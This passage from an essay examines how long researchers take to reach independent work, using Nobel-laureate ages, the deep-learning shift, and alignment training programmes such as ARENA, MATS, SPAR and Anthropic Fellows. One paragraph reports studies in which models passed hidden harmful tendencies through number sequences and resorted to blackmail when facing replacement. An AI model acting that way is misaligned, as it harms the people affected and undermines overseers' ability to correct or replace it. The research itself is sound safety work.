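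The most direct test would be to give some people independence early and follow their work. NIH already has small programmes for early-career researchers, including the DP5 award. In 2025, its 12 first-time winners had a median age of 34, compared with 43 for first-time winners of the standard R01. Comparing the two groups' work would be misleading, because NIH probably chose unusually promising people for the DP5. A fairer comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed the DP5 and became independent later. If the winners' work at 35 was as good as the others' at 42, the extra years were probably unnecessary. If the winners' early projects were clearly weaker, they may have needed the time to learn.

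If queues and credentials cause most of the delay in reaching independence, a young field can avoid it by letting people lead projects as soon as they are able to. An alignment organization, for instance, can do this without waiting for a university to create a post. If the delay comes from the amount people have to learn, early independence won't remove it, and newcomers who skip the learning may repeat old work or miss known errors. The field would then have to teach more efficiently or divide the knowledge among specialists. However, people who could already do good work lose years of it if they are made to wait.

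## Scientific revolutions, new fields and younger contributors

If training gets longer because there is more to learn, it should get shorter when some of the old knowledge becomes unnecessary. Physics in the early twentieth century is the best-documented case. Within about three decades, physicists replaced their basic account of matter and light with quantum mechanics, and many did prize-winning work unusually young during that time.

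### Accumulation and revolution

In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn distinguished two kinds of scientific progress. In normal science, researchers accept a common framework and extend it. In a paradigm shift, they replace the framework because there are too many results it can't explain. Early twentieth-century physics was his leading example.

Extending a theory adds to what the next student must learn, but replacing it may let her skip much of the earlier work. Jones writes that physicists in the early 1900s faced a limited set of new puzzles that existing theory could not solve. A student could learn those puzzles fairly quickly, and older physicists got little help from their mastery of the old theory. Once quantum mechanics had firm foundations in the late 1920s, physicists went back to extending a shared theory, and the amount to learn grew again.

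Jones also infers from innovators' ages, which rose over most of the century, that knowledge mostly accumulates and that revolutions are rare. This inference holds only if the amount to learn is what delays people. A revolution in one part of a field might also leave the field's average age unchanged.

### Physics laureates and quantum mechanics

Jones and Weinberg dated the prize-winning work of 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine who won between 1900 and 2008. For work done by 1905, the laureates' average age when they did it was between 36 and 38 in all three fields. For work done from 1985 onwards, it was 50.3 in physics, 46.3 in chemistry and 45.0 in medicine.

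Nobel laureates in physics did their prize-winning work at younger ages in the early twentieth century, then at older ages. About 20% of early laureates did this work by the age of 30, and in physics this share peaked at 31% in 1923. The share of physics laureates who did it by 40 rose from 60% to a peak of 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no such peak. In chemistry, the share by 40 fell from about two-thirds to almost none over the century. In medicine it changed little, though prize-winning work before 30 became very rare there too.

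Other features of physics changed at around the same time. The table shows when each peaked, according to curves that Jones and Weinberg fitted to the data.

| Measure in physics | Peak year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning work by age 30 | 1923 | 1905–1942 |
| Prize-winning work by age 40 | 1934 | 1924–1944 |
| Prize-winning work with an important theoretical part | 1933 | 1925–1942 |
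| Doctorate by age 25 | 1911 | 1886–1936 |
| Tendency of leading papers to cite recent work | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

The intervals overlap, but the one for early doctorates covers 50 years, so it barely dates the peak. The numbers are also small. There were 182 physics laureates over more than a century, so 31% of one decade's laureates is only about five people. Jones and Weinberg found similar shifts in physics when they used sources other than the Nobel Prize, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the prize.

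The citation measure uses many more observations. Jones and Weinberg calculated the average age of the work cited by each year's 100 most-cited papers in each field, then subtracted the average for other sciences and engineering to remove changes common to all fields. In the 1930s, the leading physics papers cited unusually recent work. When Jones and Weinberg followed the same physicists over time, they found that individuals also shifted towards citing recent work, most strongly around 1920, so the change did not come only from newcomers who had read little.

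In the Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age*, Weinberg reasons that if physicists cited mostly recent work, older scientists' more complete knowledge of earlier work probably gave them no advantage.

### Theorists and Heisenberg's examination

Theorists do great work younger than experimenters, and physicists turned towards theory during these years. Jones and Weinberg estimate the relationship across all three fields as

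age at prize-winning work = 31.9 + 0.304 × age at highest degree − 4.4 if the work is theoretical

On average, an experimenter who received her doctorate at 25 would do her great work at 39.5, and a theorist who received hers at the same age would do it at 35.1. For an experimenter who received her doctorate at 30, the estimate is 41.0, so five more years of training are associated with a delay of only about a year and a half.

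The turn towards theory can explain only part of the change in physics. Theoretical work peaked at 46% of prize-winning contributions, and a fall from that peak to zero would have raised the average age by only about two years (0.46 × 4.4). The actual rise between the early and late periods was 13.4 years. Jones and Weinberg also find both the early move towards youth and the later ageing among theorists and experimenters separately.

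Jones and Weinberg use Heisenberg to illustrate both influences. He worked in abstract theory and developed matrix mechanics and the uncertainty principle within four years of nearly failing his doctoral examination. They suggest that training in classical physics may have become less important by then. He was not unusually young for a leading physicist of the time, since Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their prize-winning work at 25 and 26.

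Heisenberg still needed some of the older knowledge that he lacked. Bohr had to correct Heisenberg's account of the microscope in 1927, as described earlier. Heisenberg also did not realise that the arrays of numbers in his 1925 paper were matrices, which mathematicians already understood. Max Born, the older physicist he was assisting, had a broader education and recognised them.

Jones and Weinberg show that early achievement, early doctorates, theoretical work and recent citations rose and fell together, but they state that they do not identify causes. They mention the norms, institutions and size of science as other possible influences. Talented students may also have chosen physics because it was exciting. This would be a selection effect, in which outcomes differ because of who entered the field and not because of how much they had to learn.

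### Why a shallow field may not have younger researchers

The physics results appear to conflict with what Jones found among ordinary inventors, who first patent at about 29 in both deep and shallow technologies. In Jones's model, people enter shallow fields until incomes are equal across fields. They get the same amount of education in every field, and those in shallow fields use it to become broader. If quantum mechanics had only made physics shallower, physicists should have started at the same age as chemists and known a larger share of their field. But they did great work at younger ages than chemists and medical scientists of the same period.

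If physics was so new that crowding had not yet happened, training would be longer in the model, because study in a shallow field is more rewarding until competitors arrive.

Training does get shorter in the model if broad knowledge becomes less valuable. In the earlier example, an innovator with royalties of 10 spent half of them on education and kept 5, because β, which measures how much breadth adds to her ideas, was 0.5. If a revolution makes old knowledge less useful and β falls to 0.25, she spends only a quarter of her royalties on education. People enter until she again keeps 5, which happens when her royalties are about 6.7. Her education then costs about 1.7, a third of what it did before. Jones gives every field the same β, so his own model does not include this case.

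Jones's *Age and Great Invention* uses a simpler model in which the amount to learn does determine how long people train. A newcomer can contribute nothing until she has studied for a certain number of years, and further study adds nothing. If a revolution removes part of what she must know, she can start contributing sooner. The two accounts differ on whether study beyond the minimum is useful. If broader knowledge keeps producing ideas, people respond to an easier field by learning more of it, but otherwise they start work once they reach the minimum.

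A revolution may also give students more reason to start research early. In the patent model, innovators pay for their education at birth and lose no working years to it. Real students do lose years, and the loss matters more if the best problems will soon be gone. Two years of study use up a twentieth of the time for someone who expects 40 good years, and a fifth for someone who expects ten. Physicists in 1925 may have had reason to hurry even if classical physics was still useful.

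Universities could produce the same contrast. Customary degree lengths may keep ages similar across technologies at any one time, but those lengths can change over decades, and individual professors can make exceptions, as Sommerfeld did for Heisenberg.

Jones's data give inventors' ages at first patent in each technology, while the Nobel data give laureates' ages when they did their great work. A revolution could lower the age of great work without changing the age at which ordinary researchers begin. Jones also had no measure of whether old knowledge in a technology had lost its value.

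Newcomers are therefore more likely to contribute early to a young field if knowledge beyond a small core adds little to their ideas, and if universities or employers let them start once they have learned that core. A field with few papers of its own can fail the first condition if it depends on statistics, mathematics or software engineering, because newcomers who know more of these may keep having better ideas. Where both conditions hold, a new field may make contributors younger again. Scientific American's *Why Nobel Laureates Are Getting Older* reports Jones's expectation that future revolutions may do this.

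### Machine learning after 2012

Machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, went through a comparable change. Until 2012, most of its leading researchers used fairly traditional statistical methods. For decades, others had discussed neural networks with many layers, an approach now called deep learning, but most of the field thought them impractical to run. Then AlexNet, an image-recognition network, greatly reduced the error rate on a standard test, and deep learning took over the field.

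Two of AlexNet's three authors did not yet have doctorates. According to the University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists*, Alex Krizhevsky had received his master's degree in 2009, and Ilya Sutskever received his doctorate in 2013. Despite the apparent similarity to Heisenberg's generation, neither was new to the subject, since Krizhevsky had finished his first degree five years before the paper and Sutskever seven. The third author, Geoffrey Hinton, was a professor who had worked on neural networks since long before they were popular, and his old knowledge had become more valuable.

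Data on larger groups of authors show only a small shift towards newcomers. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) covers natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The median author's academic age, a measure of time since first publishing, had been rising slowly since the 1960s. It was 3 years from 2007 to 2015 and 2 years afterwards, a fall that roughly coincides with the rise of deep learning.

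Rapid growth alone could have caused this. Suppose 100 people enter a field each year and each publishes for four years. Their median academic age is between two and three years. If the number of entrants instead doubles every year, more than half of authors are in their first year, even though nobody has trained for less time.

Senior researchers also remained common. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) finds that authors fall into a junior group, with an academic age of about 3 to 5 years, and a senior group, at about 18 to 20 years. As with AlexNet, junior authors often work with someone much more experienced. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of recently published researchers, 33% of respondents were doctoral students, 41% were faculty or senior managers, and only 2% were undergraduates or master's students. The survey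 may have under-represented students, but it gives little evidence that many people were publishing without any doctoral training.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in 2025, is a popular example of success by inexperienced researchers. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, disputes this because the company's 31 main contributors averaged over 1,500 citations each. But citations are a poor measure of experience, since a researcher can collect many within a year, however long they trained. Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* reports that the group's median later rose from roughly 700 to 1,200, partly because other researchers quickly cited DeepSeek's 2025 work.

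### What happened to the established researchers

If deep learning made older expertise less valuable, researchers who kept relying on that expertise should have lost influence. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) tested this in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*. They identified 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers at those conferences until 2022. For each year, they scored how similar a researcher's new papers were to her earlier ones, from 0 to 100, and ranked the new papers by citations among those at the same conference that year.

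After 2012, a researcher whose work was 10 points closer to her earlier papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower. The penalty was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew after that. Only about a fifth of it came from the declining popularity of her topics. However, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers.

The effect is modest, and Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that persistence causes it. When they compared 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent researchers ranked only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

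Their results on seniority fit the physics comparison less well. They found no strong evidence that researchers' influence fell with experience. Junior people were more likely than senior ones to stop publishing at the two conferences. That may partly reflect students who finished their degrees and left for other work, but it is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for the young. The study can't show whether newcomers did better, because it includes only people who had published before 2013.

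The penalty for persistence also seems to contradict the experience of mathematicians after 1990, when specialists did best in the areas that changed fastest. Kuhn's distinction may explain the difference. Soviet results extended what those specialists already knew, so their knowledge helped them use the new work, whereas deep learning replaced some of the methods that machine learning researchers had spent years mastering.

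### The age of cited work in machine learning

The average age of the work that AI researchers cite fell after 2013, as it did in physics. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analysed about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields. In the AI fields, the average age of cited work fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied about 71,500 NLP papers and found that about 62% of the works cited in them came from the previous five years. The median age of cited work rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall.

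The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) finds that the average age of work cited in NLP was only 12.8% below its 2015 peak, while in other fields it was 2.2% below its 2019 peak. NLP and machine learning still cited the most recent work of the fields compared, with average ages of 9.4 and 9.6 years. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the age of work cited by industry-funded AI papers fell steadily from 2018 to 2022.

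Nguyen and Eger attribute the trend to the speed at which these fields produce new work. Half of a field's papers are less than ten years old if its total number of papers doubles every ten years, and less than two years old if the total doubles every two years. Reference lists therefore become younger as a field grows faster, even if researchers need the older work as much as before. This objection also weakens the physics evidence somewhat, since subtracting the average for other sciences does not remove the effect of physics's own growth.

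Researchers may also cite recent work because they don't know the older work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares reward models with evaluation metrics, both of which score the output of AI systems. Reward models learn to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use them to train language models, which puts them close to alignment research. Evaluation metrics measure the quality of generated text and belong to an older tradition. Reward model papers published in 2025 cited work 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics. The paper suggests that reward model researchers may be overlooking insights from before large language models became popular, though it also notes that new results quickly make the area's benchmarks irrelevant.

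A newcomer who reads only recent papers can reach the current questions sooner, whether the older work is obsolete or merely neglected. She loses nothing by skipping obsolete work, but if the work is only neglected, she may spend months rediscovering a known problem, which someone with a broader education could avoid. Citation ages alone can't show whether older work is obsolete or neglected. Checking how often new papers repeat results or mistakes already described in the older literature would be a better test.

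Recent work can also take a lot of time to read. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) shows that reference lists at NeurIPS grew between 1987 and 2024 and that papers have become harder to read. The lists may have grown partly because of customs, such as citing more rival methods to satisfy reviewers. But if researchers have to read more of the recent work, machine learning has replaced part of the old burden of knowledge with a new one, and newcomers may not save much time overall.

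## How people enter alignment research

Alignment research is young, but it relies on older fields such as mathematics and software engineering, so how long a newcomer needs to train depends on how much of those fields she already knows. Several organizations run short apprenticeships lasting from five weeks to four months. Their curricula, admission figures and alumni surveys are the main evidence on what people need to learn and how participants fare afterwards. Most of these programmes describe their subject as AI safety, a broader term that also covers policy and security, so a graduate who works in AI safety may not do alignment research.

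### What newcomers have to learn

ARENA, a full-time course in London, teaches the machine learning skills that alignment researchers use. Its eighth run, in May and June 2026, lasted five weeks. An optional first week covered neural networks and the software for building them. The second covered transformers, the design behind today's language models, and interpretability. The third covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth covered evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Participants spent the last week on a project.

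Afterwards, the 26 participants estimated how long they would have taken to learn each part alone to the same standard.

| Part of the course | Time on the course | Estimated time alone | Where the material comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1 week | 2.6 weeks | Machine learning in general |
| Transformers and interpretability | 1 week | 2.4 weeks | Both |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 week | 3.3 weeks | Mostly machine learning in general |
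| Evaluations | 1 week | 1.3 weeks | Mostly alignment research |
| Total | 4 weeks | 9.6 weeks | |

Neural networks and reinforcement learning, which any machine learning student might learn, account for 5.9 of the 9.6 weeks. The other 3.7 weeks cover interpretability and evaluations, and even some of that is general, since participants build a transformer from scratch. These figures are guesses by people who had just finished the course and rated their own ability in the three specialist subjects at only 6 to 7 out of 10. But even if they underestimated the time by a factor of three, someone studying alone would need less than three months to learn the part closest to alignment.

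Neel Nanda, who supervises newcomers to interpretability, recommends an even shorter start. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he allows at most a month for the basics, assuming the reader knows Python and some machine learning. In that time, newcomers should write a small transformer and learn a few core techniques. These include linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal numbers encode a particular piece of information. They also include activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. After the basics, they spend two to four weeks on practice projects of one to five days each, then move to more ambitious work in sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda argues that people learn faster once they have a project, because it shows them what they don't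 know.

He also says that interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results. So his timetable may be too short for other kinds of alignment research. An earlier guide by Nanda and Smith lists linear algebra among the core skills and argues that people wildly overestimate what they need.

Experiments on trained models demand more engineering. MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, weighs several skills when it selects people for experimental work. The weights appear in a set of unsigned analyses from May 2026, on a website separate from the programme's own. Some of their text contradicts their tables, so the figures need some caution. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), the formula for summer 2026 was

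score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical part made up 35% of an applicant's total score. Half of it came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics, so mathematics made up only 7% of the total. The programme also adjusted the research score for the relevance of an applicant's experience, leaving it unchanged if the experience was directly relevant and multiplying it by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area or by 0.60 if it was distant.

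If a physicist's research skills earn 8 out of 10, the lowest multiplier reduces that to 4.8 and lowers her overall score by 1.6 points. To make up for this, she would need a technical score about 4.6 points higher than that of a rival with relevant experience. The people who chose these weights evidently thought that more than half of a researcher's skill carries over from an unrelated field, but the weights are not evidence that it does.

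According to MATS (2026), among the mentors who made the final choices, those in interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. Control means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its users, and oversight means checking work that people can't easily judge for themselves.

Among alignment researchers, theorists draw the most on other fields. Research on debate between AI systems, for example, uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The alignment literature on debate may take only a few weeks to read, so most of a theorist's preparation is in other fields. ARENA's course doesn't teach theory, and the MATS formula above applies only to experimental work.

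| Kind of work | Borrowed from older fields | Developed largely by alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on trained models | Programming, training language models, statistics, experimental design | Tests for deception and other failures, methods of control |
| Interpretability | Linear algebra, programming, how transformers work | Techniques for finding and changing what a model represents, and their known limits |
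| Theory | Proof-based mathematics, probability, complexity theory | Formal definitions of alignment problems |

Alignment research is a young field, but it isn't shallow, because depth of knowledge in Jones's sense includes material borrowed from other fields. People who have already learned that material for another reason, such as a computer science degree, can enter quickly, while others need years of study.

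### How quickly the material goes out of date

Techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months, according to ARENA, which revises its course regularly. The eighth course added material on control and several recent interpretability methods. One participant asked whether the course should cut back on interpretability because industry priorities were changing.

Nanda's guide describes fads in interpretability, lines of work that are popular for a year or so until researchers find their limits and move on. People who learn the field from its published papers often unknowingly start on a question that others have dropped. His most recent example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Many papers, including some of his own, slightly improved the tool or simply applied it to something new. He thinks the tool is still useful,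 but that the field no longer learns much from such papers.

He once hoped that researchers could completely reverse engineer a model into something people can understand, but he now considers this basically doomed. He prefers to study the high-level features of models that help with practical problems, such as detecting lies.

Even when students can skip an outdated method, they still need to know that it failed and why, or they may try it again. They can't learn from a 2023 paper that researchers lost interest in its method two years later, but a mentor can explain this in a minute. Knowledge borrowed from other fields, such as linear algebra and statistics, takes longer to acquire but stays useful longer because it changes much more slowly.

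### What the programmes offer

MATS ran its summer 2026 programme from June to August, with offices in Berkeley and London. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. According to SPAR, participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. That is about 65 to 260 hours in total, or one and a half to six and a half weeks of full-time work. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic started a six-month fellowship with 10 to 15 places, mainly for mid-career technical people. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part.

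| Programme | Length | Applications | Offers or places | Share admitted | Support for each participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May 2026 | 5 weeks, full-time | 571 | 30 or 35 offers | 5–6% | Housing and meals |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time | About 2,200 | About 120 offers | About 5% | $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing |
| SPAR, latest round | 3 months, part-time | 6,000 | Over 500 expected | Over 8% | No figure |
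| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full-time | No figure | Over 200 since early 2025 | No figure | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing |

ARENA's report gives 30 offers in one place and 35 in another. The higher number fits the report's other figures, since eight people could not attend and 27 started. The SPAR figures come from Kairos (2026), which runs the program.

Four months of Anthropic's stipend and computing budget come to about $126,000 per person (about $66,000 for the stipend and $60,000 for computing), compared with $27,000 plus housing at MATS. Neither total includes the mentors' time.

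Admission rates are an imprecise measure of how hard the programmes are to enter. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says many of the additional ones seem weaker. Many applicants said recent events, such as the attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, had drawn them to the subject. The programmes' applicants also overlap, since one person can apply to several.

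People also wait for programmes to start. ARENA closed its applications on 8 March 2026 and began teaching its five-week course 11 weeks later, on 25 May. MATS closed its summer applications on 18 January, more than four months before the June start of its 12-week programme. Someone who takes both might spend only 17 weeks in them but need a year or more to finish both, especially if one rejects her the first time. Her age at first paper would include these waits, even though she may learn little during them.

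### What participants already knew

Of the 26 people who completed ARENA's eighth course, 12 held or were pursuing doctorates, eight master's degrees and six bachelor's degrees. Eight had come directly from AI safety work or another fellowship. Some had expertise in subjects as distant as epidemiology and particle physics. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme, and it selects people partly for their skill in Python.

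MATS also admits people with years of training. It says its participants include undergraduates, doctoral students and senior engineers, and it expects them to know the main arguments about AI risk before they arrive. The survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reportedly found that 40% of the alumni had a bachelor's degree when they joined the program, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate.

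In the 2026 analysis, the share of applicants that MATS classed as doctoral also rose, from 20% in its sixth cohort to 28% in its ninth, then fell to 8% in its tenth. The fall is probably due to an error or a change in how MATS recorded degrees, since the shares for all education levels add up to about 100% in earlier cohorts but only 75% in the tenth.

Many participants join a short programme after years of university study. Someone who spends four years in college and three in a doctoral programme and then completes ARENA and MATS has trained for more than seven years, and the two programmes make up about 4% of that time. The degrees provided the knowledge borrowed from other fields and some research experience.

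People can also enter without a doctorate. If the 2024 survey is right, four in five MATS alumni didn't have one when they joined, though some may have been studying for one. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. But it also advertises for people with a strong technical background who are fluent in Python, so it is relaxing its requirements for credentials more than for knowledge.

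### Papers that began in the programmes

Anthropic says that more than 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. According to an advertisement for the cohorts starting in July 2026, over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The figures may differ because the most recent fellows have had less time to publish, or because some papers remain unpublished.

Researchers on one of the programme's projects discovered an effect they call subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers carefully filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. The finding matters for alignment because developers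 often train one model on the output of another.

In another project, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Other fellows built a public tool for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and a method that needs only a few examples to block new ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic uses that method in its own safeguards.

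The company chose these examples from the work of more than 200 people, so they show what the best fellows can do in a few months rather than what a typical fellow does. Still, they seem to be more than minor extensions of earlier papers.

The MATS figures cover a whole population of fellows. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) counts the tracked alumni who have published at least one paper since the programme. It assigns each person to the last cohort they attended. Cohorts whose numbers end in .1 appear to be extensions for people who stayed on after the main programme.

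| Cohort | Left after the main programme | Of whom published | Stayed for the extension | Of whom published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 54% | 25 | 76% |
| 6 | 42 | 62% | 33 | 94% |
| 7 | 27 | 70% | 46 | 80% |
| 8 | 21 | 48% | 75 | 63% |

In every cohort, people who stayed longer were more likely to publish. The additional supervision may have helped them, but MATS may also have kept its most promising fellows, or those whose projects were closest to a paper. The 87 people in the ninth cohort had only about six months to publish, which is probably why just 12 had done so.

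Some MATS fellows who publish after the programme might have done so without it. In the 2024 alumni survey, 10% of respondents said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the paper's quality much higher. So about a quarter reported publishing at least a month sooner, which is much less than the share of fellows who go on to publish.

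### Jobs after the programmes

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active companies or organizations in the area. Rates were higher for some cohorts in the programme's 2025 alumni survey, but the survey covers only people who chose to answer, and MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound.

The survey is more useful for what alumni thought had helped them. Better research or technical skills received 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The CV and the reference together received 51 mentions, more than skills. If alumni are right, part of the programme's value is that it signals ability.

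A course's job figures can include people who were hired before it began. Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth course had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the end, but ARENA notes that all six had secured them before the course started, so it can't have been the reason they were hired. Another six were in a hiring process, and two of those processes began because the person was at ARENA. The course may have helped the other participants do better in interviews or in their new jobs.

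ARENA's evidence on skills comes from participants' ratings of their own ability before and after the program. The average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. These ratings aren't test results, and participants may have been generous to themselves after five enjoyable weeks. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than learning it faster.

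Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university groups, found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for these people and staff checked each one. Kairos calls the count conservative but does not give the total number of participants. SPAR alone now expects to take more than 500 people in a single round.

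Kairos also says that its most promising participants (for SPAR, roughly the top tenth) now start to have an impact within about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It thinks this is mostly because people feel more urgency and some leave university or well-paid jobs to begin sooner, and doesn't attribute the change to better training. As with the physicists of 1925, people may start early because they think the best opportunities won't last, not because they have less to learn.

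### What would have happened without the programme

A programme that admits one applicant in twenty will have successful graduates even if it teaches them nothing. If 80% of its alumni work in the field, but 60% of all alumni would have done so anyway, the programme's effect is 20 percentage points and the other 60 are due to selection. To estimate that 60%, we need to know what happened to similar applicants who didn't get in.

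MATS's analyses follow the later careers of people it admitted, and ARENA and Kairos report on their own participants, so the published figures don't show how rejected applicants fared. The closest evidence is MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), which compared fellows' applications in three cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A standard coding test helped predict admission but not performance in the programme.

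The MATS ratings are too limited to show that previous training hardly matters. Everyone rated had already passed a demanding selection, so the differences that remain between them are small. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of who scores the most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall, but a short person is still very unlikely to become a professional. Each cohort also included only 55 to 67 people with complete records, and mentors tended to rate a fellow similarly on every quality, which suggests that they were recording a general impression.

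MATS made about 120 offers in summer 2026 and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). If reviewers can't reliably rank applicants near the top, those who just missed a place should be much like those who just got one, which would make a fair comparison easier. MATS could follow both groups for two years and compare their papers and jobs, accounting for waiting-list applicants who got in later or joined another programme. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points in the share working in the field would be hard to distinguish from chance, so MATS would probably need to combine several cohorts.

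### Mentors and the people organizations lack

The supply of mentors has limited how many newcomers the field can train. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors. A year later it accepted 77 participants, having hoped for more of both. By summer 2026 it had about 100 mentors and places for about 120 participants, so the number of mentors had grown much faster than the size of the program.

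Mentoring takes time but also gives researchers help with their own work, which may be one reason so many do it. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and its mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week mentoring. It usually looks for mentors with the research experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS participant, so someone could finish the 12-week MATS programme and soon be supervising others.

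Inexperienced mentors are common in a field that grows quickly. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he entered interpretability when it was tiny, and that people in a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely fast. But a mentor who has done only one or two projects has seen few ideas fail, so she may be less able to warn a student away from a bad one. Nanda writes in his guide that many mentors are not great researchers. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support the less experienced mentors in SPAR, its mentoring program.

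Organizations that recruit and train people now say that other staff are scarcer than researchers. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which runs shared offices and programmes for AI safety researchers, argued that one of the largest gaps was in generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. They think that ambitious junior people choose research fellowships because they are a recognised route, and then become full-time researchers even when other work would suit them better. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for an online event, makes the same argument and reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only a few.

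Kairos and Constellation were launching a residency for generalists when they published their argument, so they had an interest in it. They also treat researchers as a single group, but an organization might have dozens of applicants who can run an experiment and still lack someone who can decide which experiments are worth running. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviewed the published evidence the same month, concludes that senior people are scarce and that the field probably needs more leaders. It also warns that many of the sources are outdated or unreliable.

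If these accounts are right, the short programmes have largely solved the problem they are best suited to, which is preparing technically trained people to run a supervised project. Many people now reach that point. Senior researchers are harder to produce this way because they are distinguished by their experience.

### Whether short training leads to derivative work

MATS and Anthropic both say that people from many backgrounds can contribute after a short period of supervised work, and the papers described above support this claim. The case for caution comes mostly from Nanda's guide, but he also recommends starting research quickly and says that people new to interpretability often publish at a leading conference after a few months with him.

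He focuses on research taste, which he describes as the intuitions that let someone find good ideas and recognise promising ones. Taste develops slowly because a researcher has to wait months to learn whether an idea was good. He tells beginners not to worry about it and to start by extending an existing paper slightly or taking a question from a mentor. He expects early work to be derivative and considers that a sensible way to learn. He also warns that novices often become confident in their ideas before they can tell which ones are bad, and that people in the field commonly repeat existing work.

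The programmes work in much the same way. Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them and shape them with the mentor. Many of the resulting papers, however original, therefore wouldn't count as independent contributions under the stricter definition. Like Heisenberg's dissertation, though, they may meet the National Research Council's lower standard.

Alumni's later work is therefore better evidence of independence than the papers they write during the programme. Founders have to choose their organization's direction, and MATS says that a tenth of its earlier alumni have founded one. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. But founders are unusual, and they may have had years of research experience before joining MATS.

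The time saved by the short route depends on whether people can develop research taste on the job. If a project takes four months, a fellow in Anthropic's programme completes one, while someone who spends five years on research could complete 15 and see how each of her ideas turned out. She could do those projects in a doctoral programme or as an employee, and Nanda thinks close supervision of doctoral students is the part of academia that works. An organization that hires a fellow after one project has to provide the rest of her training, so it needs senior researchers with enough time to do that.

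## AI tools and the time needed to learn a field

A newcomer who has finished one project still has most of her training ahead of her, and AI systems can now help with much of it. They summarise papers, explain unfamiliar methods, write code and run experiments. But they may also do work she would have learned from doing herself, and if they speed up discovery, she will have more to learn.

### AI in Jones's model

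Jones's original model doesn't include AI but is easy to extend. The table starts from the earlier example, a field with a depth of 20 where ε is 1 and innovators work in teams of four, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Depth D | Knowledge learned | Breadth b | People per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| AI tutoring halves the cost of learning | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
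| AI supplies half of the circle, and nobody learns more | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Faster discovery doubles the depth | 40 | 5 | 0.125 | 8 |
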